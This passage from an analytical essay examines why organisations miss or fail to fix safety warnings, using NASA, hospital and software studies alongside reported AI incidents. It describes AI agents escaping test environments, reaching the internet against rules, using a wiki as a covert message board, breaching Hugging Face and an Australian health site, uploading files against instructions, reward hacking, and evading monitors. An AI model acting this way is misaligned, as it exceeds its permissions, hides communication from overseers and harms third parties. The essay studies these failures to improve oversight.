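- Settle who can pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

A list of behaviours that staff must escalate would have helped most on 27 June, because the on-call staff would not have had to work out for themselves why an unauthorised message board was serious. The last change concerns who has the authority to stop an evaluation. OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" against stopping, so it is unclear whether they could have stopped the evaluation themselves or could only recommend stopping.

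OpenAI now also expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, work continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. Under the new rule, a responder who does not understand an alert has to pause the work, so losing a warning's meaning in a handoff should do less damage.

Centralising the response puts the necessary expertise in one place, but the people who first notice something odd still have to pass it on. The team that saw the agents reach the internet in May would have to recognise this as an incident and report it, and an automatic alert would help only if the monitor covered that team's work. Nobody outside the company has yet shown that its published plan works.

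Independent evidence about the missed warnings is scarce. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They read over a thousand agent transcripts but concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their review excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation process, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. The review therefore provides strong evidence about the agents but almost none about why staff did not escalate what they saw.

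Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, are more alarmed by the limits of the investigation than by its findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains no employee's reasoning. This makes the case harder to learn from, because outsiders cannot tell whether the on-call staff on 27 June misunderstood the alert, lacked the authority to act on it or feared delaying the work.

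### A warning that reached the executives

Some warnings at OpenAI apparently did reach top executives. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that two employees wrote to the executives months before the incident, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

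If this account is right, the warning reached people with the power to act, who understood it well enough to answer it and chose to keep to the schedule. Better handoffs would not have changed their decision. The gap they were warned about also turned out to matter. OpenAI later tested its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning, which had not been running on the evaluations involved, and concluded that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

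The report relies on messages that the journalists saw and on employees who spoke anonymously, so the executives' side may be missing. The employees' warning was also more general than the observations of May and June, and executives can reasonably reject some general requests for more monitoring. But if they rejected this one to protect a release date, they made a decision and can be asked to defend it. This part of the case is therefore much weaker evidence than the events of 27 June to 7 July that splitting up the work destroys responsibility.

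The two explanations are compatible. Staff who know that executives have put the schedule first may want a stronger reason to stop an evaluation, and may not bother to report something strange that seems under control. But nobody has published evidence that the on-call staff thought this way, or even that they knew about the emails.

### Whether the signals were clear at the time

Part of OpenAI's defence is that the warnings look obvious only in hindsight. Its technical report and a shorter account, published on the same day, both refer to the benefit of hindsight. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the shorter account says that they "should have", which is a stronger admission.

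The defence should be taken seriously, because hindsight distorts judgement. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, asked people to read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judge how likely each outcome had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those who had been told that the British won gave it 57%, even though they were supposed to judge only from the rest of the description. Readers of a timeline that ends with a break-in at Hugging Face will also tend to overestimate how likely the break-in looked beforehand.

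In Vaughan's account of *Challenger*, engineers had received many signals about the seals over the years, but some were ambiguous, some seemed weak, and some came so often that they became routine. OpenAI's staff may have been in a similar position. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* relays a Reuters report that the company often ran several evaluations at once, which produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. It also quotes an employee who told TIME that models had escaped from test environments before and that staff always tried to patch the holes.

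How much this excuses depends on how many alerts looked equally worrying. If staff received 100 alerts like the one on 27 June and only one came before a serious break-in, stopping the evaluation every time would have interrupted 99 harmless runs. With three such alerts, it would have interrupted only two. OpenAI has not published how many there were. A fairer test than reading the timeline would be to mix the June alert with others from the same weeks, show them to experienced responders who do not know what happened, and ask which ones justify a pause.

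Some of the failures could have been recognised without hindsight, though. The team in May could have recognised that the agents were on the internet against the rules without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. The on-call staff in June had already traced the activity to its source. The hindsight defence is weakest for 5 and 6 July, when the leaders were dealing with a serious compromise of a server that their own staff had investigated the week before. They would have learned about the message board from a routine check for earlier incidents on that server.

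The leaders as individuals have a stronger claim that they are being judged in hindsight, because closing the known weakness and resuming the tests may have been reasonable given only what they knew. They can still be asked why a record from 27 June did not reach them.

Even if they had known, they might not have prevented the break-in. They might have kept the tests closed for longer or watched the new server more carefully, or they might have concluded that the rebuild had dealt with the message board. The warnings show that OpenAI had chances to respond earlier, but not that any one of them would have been enough to prevent the break-in.

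### The slow notice to Australia

Hindsight is no excuse for a delay in passing on something the company already knows. In June 2026, another OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing earlier training incidents after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. It notified the government on 10 September, by email to a publicly listed address. (Pearlman dates the access to 18 June. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July.)

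The agent took no personal health records, and the government did not consider the information particularly sensitive. The more useful lesson is in how OpenAI reported the breach. It waited at least ten days, and possibly nearly six weeks, then emailed an address not assigned to any particular person, so whoever opened the email had to recognise that it was urgent and work out who should deal with it.

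The handoffs that followed were slow too. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the website, took another five days to inform the country's cybersecurity agency, according to the Greek news site Dnews. KBIA reported that the government was not confident it understood what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September, twelve days after the government received the information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the way OpenAI had notified the government unacceptable. He also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

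The delay within OpenAI may have been deliberate. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". This suggests that OpenAI had been waiting until it knew more. According to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the company had also stayed quiet for weeks about agents that used a German wiki as a message board, and confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

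Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately and keep them updated. That should shorten the first delay. But an email to a general inbox could still go unread, so OpenAI would also need to know whom to call at each organisation and check that this person had understood the warning.

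## Why known failures come back

A failure can return even after the right people are warned, because they may fix the reported case without removing its cause. Suppose engineers at the hypothetical developer receive the red-teamer's forty-exchange conversation and add a filter to block it. The model passes the re-test. But the training data still contains few long conversations, so a user who chats for forty exchanges about a slightly different subject still gets the forbidden help.

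Blocking that one conversation is *first-order problem solving*, in which a worker gets past an obstacle and carries on. *Second-order problem solving* also addresses the cause, to make the problem less likely to recur. For this weakness, the company would have to add long conversations to the training material and the evaluation team's test set, then test the model on conversations nobody has reported.

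Known failures can come back when people treat a patch as the complete fix and leave the underlying cause in place. Patching first (first-order problem solving) is still often right, because a filter that takes an afternoon to write may protect users during the month a deeper repair takes.

### What nurses did about everyday failures

For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003), Tucker and Edmondson watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and recorded 194 failures. Twenty-eight were errors, in which someone did a task wrongly or unnecessarily. The other 166 were problems, such as missing medication or broken equipment, that kept a nurse from doing a task as planned.

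The nurses patched 93% of the problems and did nothing more about them. One nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, including extra sets for her colleagues, which could have left that unit short. Harvard Gazette's *When problem-solving is a problem* (2002) describes nurses repeatedly searching the nursery for security tags that had fallen off newborns' ankles.

The remaining 7% is about 12 problems, and the researchers counted generously, since a nurse only had to draw somebody's attention to the problem, for example by telling a manager. According to PSQH's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, which summarises the research, only one response changed the system to make the problem less likely to recur.

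These nurses took their responsibilities seriously. Nine out of ten of those the researchers watched for a whole shift worked an average of 45 unpaid minutes afterwards to finish caring for their patients. One rang her unit at four in the morning after remembering something she should have told the next nurse. Their dedication may even have helped the problems return, because asking why the linen had run out would have left them less time for patients. Similarly, an AI safety engineer could care a great deal about safety and fix every problem found without addressing its cause.

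So it matters what people feel responsible *for*, not only whether they feel responsible. The division of work matters too. In 91% of the problems, information or materials had not reached the nurse properly, so the cause was often in a department she had no authority over. To get it fixed, she would have had to tell that department, but nurses rarely did. When they needed help, they usually asked someone they knew well instead of the person best placed to correct the problem. Seventy percent of the nurses interviewed thought their manager expected them to cope with daily disruptions alone.

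The researchers mostly chose hospitals with a reputation for excellent nursing, so bad nursing is an unlikely explanation. But they had no comparison group in which one team controlled the whole process. They may also have missed repairs that a manager made weeks later, and some of the problems may have been too small to justify more than a patch. The 93% describes how busy front-line workers respond to a problem, not how often the problem came back.

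### Why prevention earns no credit

Suppose an engineer works through the night to block an attack two days before a launch. Everyone sees what she did. If she had spent March adding long conversations to the training material, the attack would have failed and nobody would have known that there was anything to prevent. An engineer at a car company made the same complaint to Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, and his remark became their title. (Splitting the work makes credit harder still to assign, because several teams may have contributed to the prevention.)

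Repenning and Sterman studied more than a dozen cases of companies trying to improve how they work, in industries including cars, semiconductors and telecommunications. They concluded that many companies fall into a *capability trap*, which works as follows.

1. A team falls behind its target, such as the number of findings it must clear before a launch.
2. Managers press for more work. People put in longer hours, and when they have no more hours to give, they take time from prevention, such as better tests, documentation and training.
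3. Output rises immediately, because the neglected tests and tools take months to become a problem.
4. Managers see the rise and conclude that pressure works.
5. The neglect eventually causes more failures, so the team falls further behind and managers press harder.

Managers can easily misread the evidence at the fourth step. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, managers need six more hours of productive work a week from each employee. Employees find two by cutting breaks and other unproductive time, and four by cutting training and improvement. Managers see only the total, so they think pressure has added six hours of effort instead of two, and overestimate its benefit threefold.

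The loop can also run in the other direction. A team that removes causes has fewer failures to patch, which gives it more time to remove causes. A small change may decide which way the loop runs. For example, a safety team might have 100 hours a month and ten known causes of failure, each of which creates eight hours of patching a month. Removing a cause takes 20 hours, and one new cause appears every month. The team spends 80 hours on patches and 20 on removing one cause, so it just keeps up. Then a launch takes 20 of its hours one month.

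| Month | Causes at the start | Hours needed for patching | Hours left for removing causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (launch) | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 88 | 12 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 91 | 9 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 96 | 4 |
| 5 | 12.7 | 102 | 0 |

By the fifth month, the team cannot keep up even with the patches. If it had received 20 *extra* hours in the first month instead, it would have started the fifth with about seven causes. The example places the team exactly at the tipping point. A real team with some spare time would recover from one busy month, but it would be in more danger if every month were a launch month.

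The model began with two projects at a carmaker. Repenning and Sterman say they then saw the same pattern in almost every organisation they studied. This supports the model but does not measure how much recurring failure it explains. Repenning and Sterman also found that engineers hid serious design problems because they feared their managers. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each hoped that somebody else's defects would come to light first. A safety team that expects trouble over every open finding would have a similar reason to record a finding as closed when it has only been patched.

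### The foam that destroyed *Columbia*

The space shuttle *Columbia* launched on 16 January 2003. During the ascent, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. The damage let hot gas into the wing when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and *Columbia* broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) shows that NASA had known about falling foam for more than twenty years. Parts of the shuttle's heat shield were so fragile that light pressure from a thumbnail could mark them. The original design rules did not allow the external tank to shed debris that could endanger the shuttle. But on the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many tiles that NASA had to replace more than 300. Foam loss is visible on 65 of the 79 missions for which the investigators had images.

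Some of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near where the shuttle was attached to the tank. The investigators found seven cases of foam coming off this ramp.

| Launch | NASA's response to the lost foam |
|---|---|
| June 1983 | Repaired the shuttle's tiles and closed the problem |
| January 1990 | Made small holes in nearby foam to let trapped gas escape, and closed the problem |
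| June 1992 | One office closed it as an "accepted flight risk", and another as not a safety issue |
| October 1992 | None, because nobody noticed until after the accident |
| March 1994 | None, because nobody noticed until after the accident |
| October 2002 | Asked the fuel tank project to find the cause, but kept flying |
| January 2003 | *Columbia* was destroyed |

The response in 1983 was first-order problem solving. The documents that closed the problem described the tile repairs, and the papers for the next flight's safety review did not mention correcting the foam loss.

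For years, somebody at NASA was required to close the problem. NASA classified each of the first three known losses as an *in-flight anomaly*, which meant that a particular part of NASA had to resolve it before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the crew or the vehicle. The groups in charge closed all three. But this duty did not ensure that anyone removed the cause, because a group could meet it by repairing the damage or by arguing that the damage was tolerable.

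Dividing the work made this easier. The tank project was responsible for the foam, the orbiter project for the damaged tiles, and an integration office for hazards that affected several parts of the shuttle. In 1992, the integration office accepted the foam as a real but tolerable risk, while the tank project considered it no safety risk, and the same inconsistency resurfaced ten years later.

After the October 2002 flight, NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the foam loss as another in-flight anomaly. A meeting chaired by the shuttle programme's manager instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a correction. This was a weaker duty, because nobody had to complete an action before the next launch. The original deadline, 5 December, was already later than the next planned launch, and NASA then moved the deadline to after *Columbia*'s return. The papers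 for *Columbia*'s own safety review did not discuss the unresolved foam loss, because the rules required this only for anomalies.

The *Columbia* accident only partly supports the claim that responsibility is lost when work is split across teams. Several groups treated the foam as different problems, but the programme's manager took part in the October decisions and had the authority to ask for more, so the whole problem reached someone who could act. The investigators also thought the schedule had influenced managers, who wanted to deliver a section of the International Space Station on time.

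### Normalisation of deviance

Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* launch decision describes a process she called the *normalisation of deviance*. People break one of their own standards and nothing terrible happens, so they use the exception to justify the next one. Eventually, they treat what they once considered dangerous as normal. Each decision can look reasonable to the people making it because it differs so little from the one before.

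NASA engineers at first regarded falling foam as a danger to the shuttle. Around 1990, staff began to call it a "turnaround" issue, meaning maintenance work between flights. In 1993, they called it "in-family", or within the range of previous experience. By that standard, the more often foam fell, the less worrying it seemed, even though nobody had shown that it was safe.

The response to damage changed too. In 1988, debris knocked a tile off *Atlantis*, and the hot gas of re-entry might have burned through the shuttle if a thick aluminium plate had not happened to lie underneath. On the second day of that flight, Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera. When staff discovered the strike on *Columbia*, also on the second day, managers declined to have the crew inspect it or to request images from orbit.

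By the safety review of 31 October 2002, the evidence for flying had become weak. In its presentation, the tank project argued that the shuttle could fly because the workers who applied the foam had long experience and foam had not yet caused dangerous damage. It also said, falsely, that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam would *not* come off the same place again, although nobody had changed anything since the last loss. The investigators later estimated that foam came off the ramp on about 10% of flights.

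Safe landings were also poor evidence that losing foam from the ramp was harmless. NASA knew at the time of four flights that had lost foam there and returned safely. Even if one such loss in four destroyed a shuttle, four harmless ones in a row would happen about 32% of the time (.75⁴). An AI developer should be equally cautious about a weakness that four users have found without hurting anyone.

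Managers had some excuse, because debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight, most strikes were small, and foam had not destroyed a shuttle in more than a hundred flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board knew the danger of hindsight and tried to reconstruct how engineers and managers had seen the foam at the time. But even then, managers could have noticed that they had no analysis to support the next flight. No procedure required anyone to update a hazard analysis after the hazard caused another anomaly.

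An executive who knowingly releases a model with the long-conversation weakness would also need an up-to-date analysis of the risk. Having accepted the weakness in an earlier release is a defence only if somebody examined the risk then and the reasons for accepting it still apply.

### Software that many people change

The hospital and shuttle cases are detailed, but they cannot show whether problems are generally more common when more people share the work. Software companies can examine this because they record who changed each part of a program and where faults later appeared.

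In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) used eight measures of how Microsoft organised the work on each of more than 3,400 program files in Windows Vista to predict which files were prone to failure. The measures included how many engineers had changed the file, how many of those had since left, and how widely its contributors were spread across the company. About 86% of the files this method marked as prone to failure were, and it found about 84% of all such files. Its predictions were better than those based on how complex the code was, how much it had changed or how thoroughly staff had tested it.

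*Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan, Murphy and colleagues, 2011) studied code ownership in Windows Vista and Windows 7. It defined a *minor contributor* as someone who had made less than 5% of the changes to a component. Components with more minor contributors had more failures, even after the researchers controlled for size, complexity and the amount of change. Many minor contributors were major contributors to a related component, so they were apparently competent engineers working away from the code they knew best. Someone from the safeguards team might be in the same position when changing the training team's code.

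Both studies came from Microsoft, and their results did not carry over well to open-source software. Foucault, Falleri and Blanc (2014), in *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, found only a weak relationship between ownership and faults in seven projects. Depending on the measure, it was significant in fewer than half of the projects or in none, and a component's size predicted faults better. They thought this might be because a few developers did most of the work, which left less variation in ownership to study. Foucault and other colleagues (2015) did find a relationship in a new set of seven projects, but ownership added little to what simpler measures already predicted.

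Another Microsoft study, *Code Ownership and Software Quality* (Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, 2015), confirmed the relationship in four products. But its ownership measures were limited as a warning system. They identified only about 38% of the source files that contained a bug, although about 74% of the files they flagged did contain one.

Measuring ownership by who wrote the code may also miss part of it. Thongtanunam and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Code Ownership*, found that many developers in two large open-source systems had reviewed changes to a component without writing any of its code. Components were more likely to have defects after release when more of their reviewers lacked expertise in them. The risk of defects may depend less on how many people work on a component than on how many of them don't know it well.

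All these correlations may also arise because hard components need more people and contain more faults. The table shows 200 invented components. Half of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones are faulty, however many people work on them.

| | Many contributors | Few contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Hard components | 80, of which 40 are faulty | 20, of which 10 are faulty |
| Easy components | 20, of which 2 are faulty | 80, of which 8 are faulty |
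| All components | 42% faulty | 18% faulty |

In the last row, components with many contributors have more than twice the risk, but the number of contributors may not be the cause. Bird and colleagues' adjustments for size and complexity reduce this problem, but a short piece of code can be hard for reasons that neither measure captures. It helps a little that engineers who worked on a component before release cannot have been responding to failures after it. But a component that gave trouble early may attract helpers and then keep giving trouble. A convincing test would randomly assign a clear main owner to some components and compare them with similar ones.

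For an AI developer, this is modest evidence against letting many people change a filter or a training environment that nobody knows well. It is weaker evidence about separating testing from building, since the studies mostly compare people who write code. The studies also count new defects together with those that engineers had already tried to fix.

### Anthropic freezes its training environments

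AI developers train models partly through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Each task runs in an *environment*, which includes the software the model can use and the rule for scoring its work. If the rule has a flaw, the model may learn to cheat, for instance by writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't work properly. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

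Reward hacking was a known failure at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company noticed only late in training that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to do it. Anthropic then built tools to detect it. In February 2026, staff saw signs of reward hacking again while training Claude Mythos Preview. They discarded three days of training to deal with the immediate case, and changed the environments so that the model would not learn the behaviour again.

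The larger problem was that by spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each flag, and staff could not filter or fix the flawed environments as fast as they accumulated. Anthropic also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Staff traced this to several misconfigurations and found other faults in code that had become messy over time. A company in the early stages of the capability trap would probably have similar problems.

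In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to the environments it used in training for about a month. The work had three parts.

- The teams responsible for environment quality and monitoring rebuilt the underlying software and the review process.
- The owners of environments tested and repaired the ones they had built.
- Every repaired environment had to be certified again before a training run could use it.

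Staff flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Anthropic says it reinstated them only once someone had fixed them. NASA could close an anomaly by repairing damaged tiles, but the owner of a flawed environment had to change the environment itself. Anthropic also kept building environments separate from checking them. If its account is accurate, separate teams can deal with known failures when one team has to make the repair and work cannot continue until it does.

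The freeze did not solve everything. Anthropic also reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have, but it does not say when this happened. Reviewers who judge many flags may become too ready to dismiss them if most turn out to be harmless, but Anthropic has not published its reviewers' reasons. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects reviewers to work more closely with the owners.

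The company's security work that spring also overlooked evaluations. In July, Anthropic disclosed that models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside evaluator's misconfigured environment left the models connected to the internet. It is unclear whether this was a recurring failure, since a warning about reward hacking does not cover an open internet connection. But it shows that a company can check one set of environments thoroughly and still rely too much on the configuration of another.

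All of this is Anthropic's own account, published a month after an embarrassing disclosure. Nobody outside the company has confirmed how many environments were flawed, how well the repairs worked or how many valid flags reviewers dismissed. The figure of over 10% could mean that many flawed environments had been missed before April, or that the new review was stricter.

Anthropic tried to estimate what its prevention had achieved, which is unusual because prevented failures are hard to count. Researchers trained a model on 80 real environments where previous models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment makes it more plausible that removing flawed environments prevents serious trouble. But the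 researchers concentrated the flaws on purpose, so the experiment does not show what would have happened if Anthropic had skipped the freeze and trained its next model on the usual mixture.

### Who has to close a report?

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a scheme for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases. The company had drawn criticism for keeping quiet about agents that used a German wiki as a message board. OpenAI explained that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

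The second reason is worryingly similar to NASA's "in-family". It makes some sense for disclosure, since the public may learn little from a tenth description of the same behaviour. Inside the company, though, a report should matter more if it resembles an earlier case, because the resemblance suggests that nobody has removed the cause.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new scheme in which any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. The case then goes onto one of three tracks.

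| Track | When OpenAI says it will publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Later, generally for complex cases that involve third parties |

Legal or security obligations can delay disclosure of the details. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a report needs further investigation. An employee who wants a case published but is overruled can take it to senior leadership.

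This should help with several of the problems that caused earlier warnings to be lost. An employee no longer has to guess whether something odd counts as an incident, and a deadline makes it harder for the company to wait until it has collected several cases. OpenAI admitted that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*).

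But these deadlines are for publishing reports. OpenAI designed the scheme so that it could publish a report before solving the problem. This is good for openness, but it means that a published report can't be counted as a fix. The company could meet every deadline while the same behaviour came back with each new model.

The six cases include several unauthorized uploads. In October 2025 and January 2026, models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. In April 2026, agents that were supposed to use only local files uploaded a workbook so that other agents could download it. The later uploads count as a recurring failure only if staff already knew about the earlier ones, and staff may not discover a failure right away. OpenAI took ten days to discover one of the other cases and about three weeks to discover another, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente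 de siguranță AI*.

Mediafax also reports that OpenAI repaired a file-system fault that had helped prevent the agents from reaching one another's files, and later switched off live internet access during training. The repair removed the reason for uploading the workbook. Switching off internet access should prevent such uploads during training, whatever the reason for them. Neither step necessarily changes the model's tendency to ignore an instruction that gets in the way, and a customer may give the released model internet access again.

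Three teams could reasonably say they had closed this report: the engineers who repaired the file system, the security staff who cut off the internet, and the alignment researchers who explained why the agents ignored the rule. The person who flagged the case should not have to close it, because they may have no power over any of these repairs, and that responsibility would discourage people from reporting. The senior leaders who review reports have the power but could easily end up with hundreds of reports to close. Mother Jones cites an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models got around monitors and safeguards.

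Someone with authority over the cause should probably own the repair, but an investigation has to establish the cause first, and somebody has to own that investigation. Another team should check the repair, testing more than the original case. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, a commentary on another set of OpenAI's cases, notes that the company tested new safeguards by replaying the situations in which a model had misbehaved, and argues for tests that vary those situations systematically. For the workbook, that could mean giving agents other obstacles and other ways around them, such as email or a shared calendar.

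Giving every employee the right to report also protects less than it seems to. NASA told the *Columbia* investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this was not true in practice. OpenAI's scheme gives employees the lesser power to flag a case, and they will probably stop using it if it seems to achieve nothing. One of the nurses told Tucker and Edmondson that her colleagues used to suggest changes, but nobody seemed to listen, "and now no one bothers trying".

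## Keeping testers separate from builders: what it gains and costs

A developer could avoid most handoffs by letting the same people build a model, test it and repair it. The red-teamer who found the long-conversation weakness would then fix it herself. Many industries still pay one group to check another's work, and economists have given two reasons for this that hold even if everyone is honest. They concern how people divide their effort between tasks and how hard they look for unwelcome evidence.

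### Why builders neglect testing

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which the employer can measure some tasks better than others. In one of their examples, teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores spend more time on what the test covers and less on curiosity and creative thinking. A flat salary avoids this, but the school then loses whatever extra effort the reward would have produced.

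Similarly, when an engineer both builds and tests a model, her managers can easily see whether she delivered a feature on time, but not the injuries her testing prevented. Suppose two engineers share the building and the testing, and the company can measure only the building. An hour of building is worth 10 to the company, and an hour of testing is worth 20 for the first 35 hours a week and nothing after that. Each engineer works 40 hours a week if paid a bonus and 35 if paid a flat salary, and a salaried engineer divides her time as the company asks.

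| Arrangement | Hours of building | Hours of testing | Weekly value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both do both, with a bonus for building | 80 | 0 | 800 |
| Both do both, on a flat salary | 35 | 35 | 1,050 |
| One builds for a bonus, the other tests on a salary | 40 | 35 | 1,100 |

The bonus makes both engineers work harder but leaves the model untested. Separating the jobs lets the company reward building without drawing anyone away from testing. Holmström and Milgrom likewise concluded, more generally, that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job with strong rewards and hard-to-measure tasks in another with weak rewards. In their economic model, the employer also does best by never making two people jointly responsible for the same task. The theory therefore supports both separate testers and a single owner for each task.

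In this example, separating the jobs is worth only 50 a week more than paying a flat salary. If handing findings from the tester to the builder costs more than that, the company should keep the jobs together. But an AI developer may not be able to pay its builders a flat salary, because engineers who own shares gain from a successful launch whatever their contracts say.

Separating testing from building protects the time a red-teamer spends looking for weaknesses, but it doesn't encourage her to follow up on them if her manager still judges her by how many she finds.

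### Why opposed roles produce more evidence

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked why courts and companies so often rely on people who argue for one side rather than on a neutral investigator. Their answer applies when an organisation cannot see how hard people looked for evidence and can reward them only according to the resulting decision.

Suppose one reviewer must search for evidence that a model is safe and for evidence that it is dangerous, and each search succeeds 60% of the time. The company releases the model if she finds only reassuring evidence, holds it back if she finds only alarming evidence, and compromises on a limited release if she finds both or neither. It rewards her when her work leads to a clear decision.

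If she searches for only one kind of evidence, she earns the reward 60% of the time. If she searches for both, she earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48% of the time (2 × .6 × .4). The second search takes effort and lowers her chance of a reward. She might try it if her first search fails, but once she has found something, she has no reason to look for evidence that would cancel it.

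Now suppose a builder argues for release and a red-teamer argues against it. Whatever the builder finds, the red-teamer's evidence moves the decision towards caution, from a full release to a limited one or from a limited release to none. The company can reward her for each step, so her search always has a 60% chance of earning her a reward. The company can likewise reward the builder for evidence that moves the decision towards release. Both of them therefore search, and in 36% of cases the company gets both kinds of evidence, which the lone reviewer would never have given it.

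Some evidence from red-teaming also supports separating testers from builders. One red-teamer told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to let that training guide where they look for faults. They become less creative and try attacks that the developers have already prepared for. A more generous reward might not help here, because the problem is that closeness limits what testers think of trying.

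Advocates in opposed roles may hide evidence that hurts their side, a drawback that Dewatripont and Tirole also considered. A builder could leave out a bad test result, and a red-teamer who gets credit for stopping releases could exaggerate a minor weakness. Each can expose the other only if both have access to the same evidence, and whoever makes the decision has to hear both of them first. In the invented case, the company employed a red-teamer to challenge releases, but the release manager read "open, under review" in a summary and the company decided without hearing her argument.

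### The three lines model

Many banks and other large companies organise this separation through the *three lines model*, which divides up risk management. The Institute of Internal Auditors published the current version in 2020, but the older name, "three lines of defence", is still common. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) works out how AI companies could use the model.

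| Line | Duty | Who might do it at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| First | Does the work and manages the risks it creates | Research and product teams |
| Second | Advises the first line, monitors it and challenges its decisions | Risk management, legal and compliance staff |
| Third | Checks independently whether the other lines work, and reports to the board | Internal auditors |

Schuett argues that the model could help a company find risks that nobody is covering, manage risks more effectively and give its board a better view of what managers are doing. These are expected benefits, not results from AI companies that have tried the model.

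This arrangement separates checking from building, but the people who train and ship the AI model remain responsible for its risks. The training team would have to make sure the long-conversation weakness was fixed, a risk team would object if the fix was too narrow, and the auditors would tell the board that the company kept launching models with dozens of open findings. A safety team can easily undermine this arrangement by helping too much. If it tracks every weakness and chases every repair, the builders may come to think of safety as the safety team's job.

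*Changing Banking for Good* (UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, 2013) found that the three lines of defence had given British banks a false sense of security, blurred responsibilities and diluted accountability. It also found that risk and compliance staff lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money. An AI developer with the same structure could have the same trouble if its safety staff rank well below its product managers.

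### When three teams share the credit for a fix

Testers find problems, but someone still has to want to fix them. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed why a group can fail to do something that would benefit all its members.

Suppose a lasting fix for the long-conversation weakness is worth 90 to the company and takes time and effort worth 40 from whichever team makes it. The fix is worth making, since it leaves a gain of 50. Any of three teams could make it. The company cannot tell who contributed what, so it shares the credit equally among the teams involved in the problem.

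| Who gets the credit | Credit for the team that makes the fix | Cost to that team | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three teams equally | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| Two teams equally | 45 | 40 | +5 |
| One team | 90 | 40 | +50 |

When three teams share the credit, each would gain 30 if another team made the fix but lose 10 by making it itself. So no team makes it, and the company misses out on a gain of 50. This can happen even when the teams fully understand the danger and agree on what to do. With two teams, each would gain 5 by making the fix and 45 if the other made it, so each has a small reason to act but would much rather wait. The incentive is strong only when one team gets all the credit.

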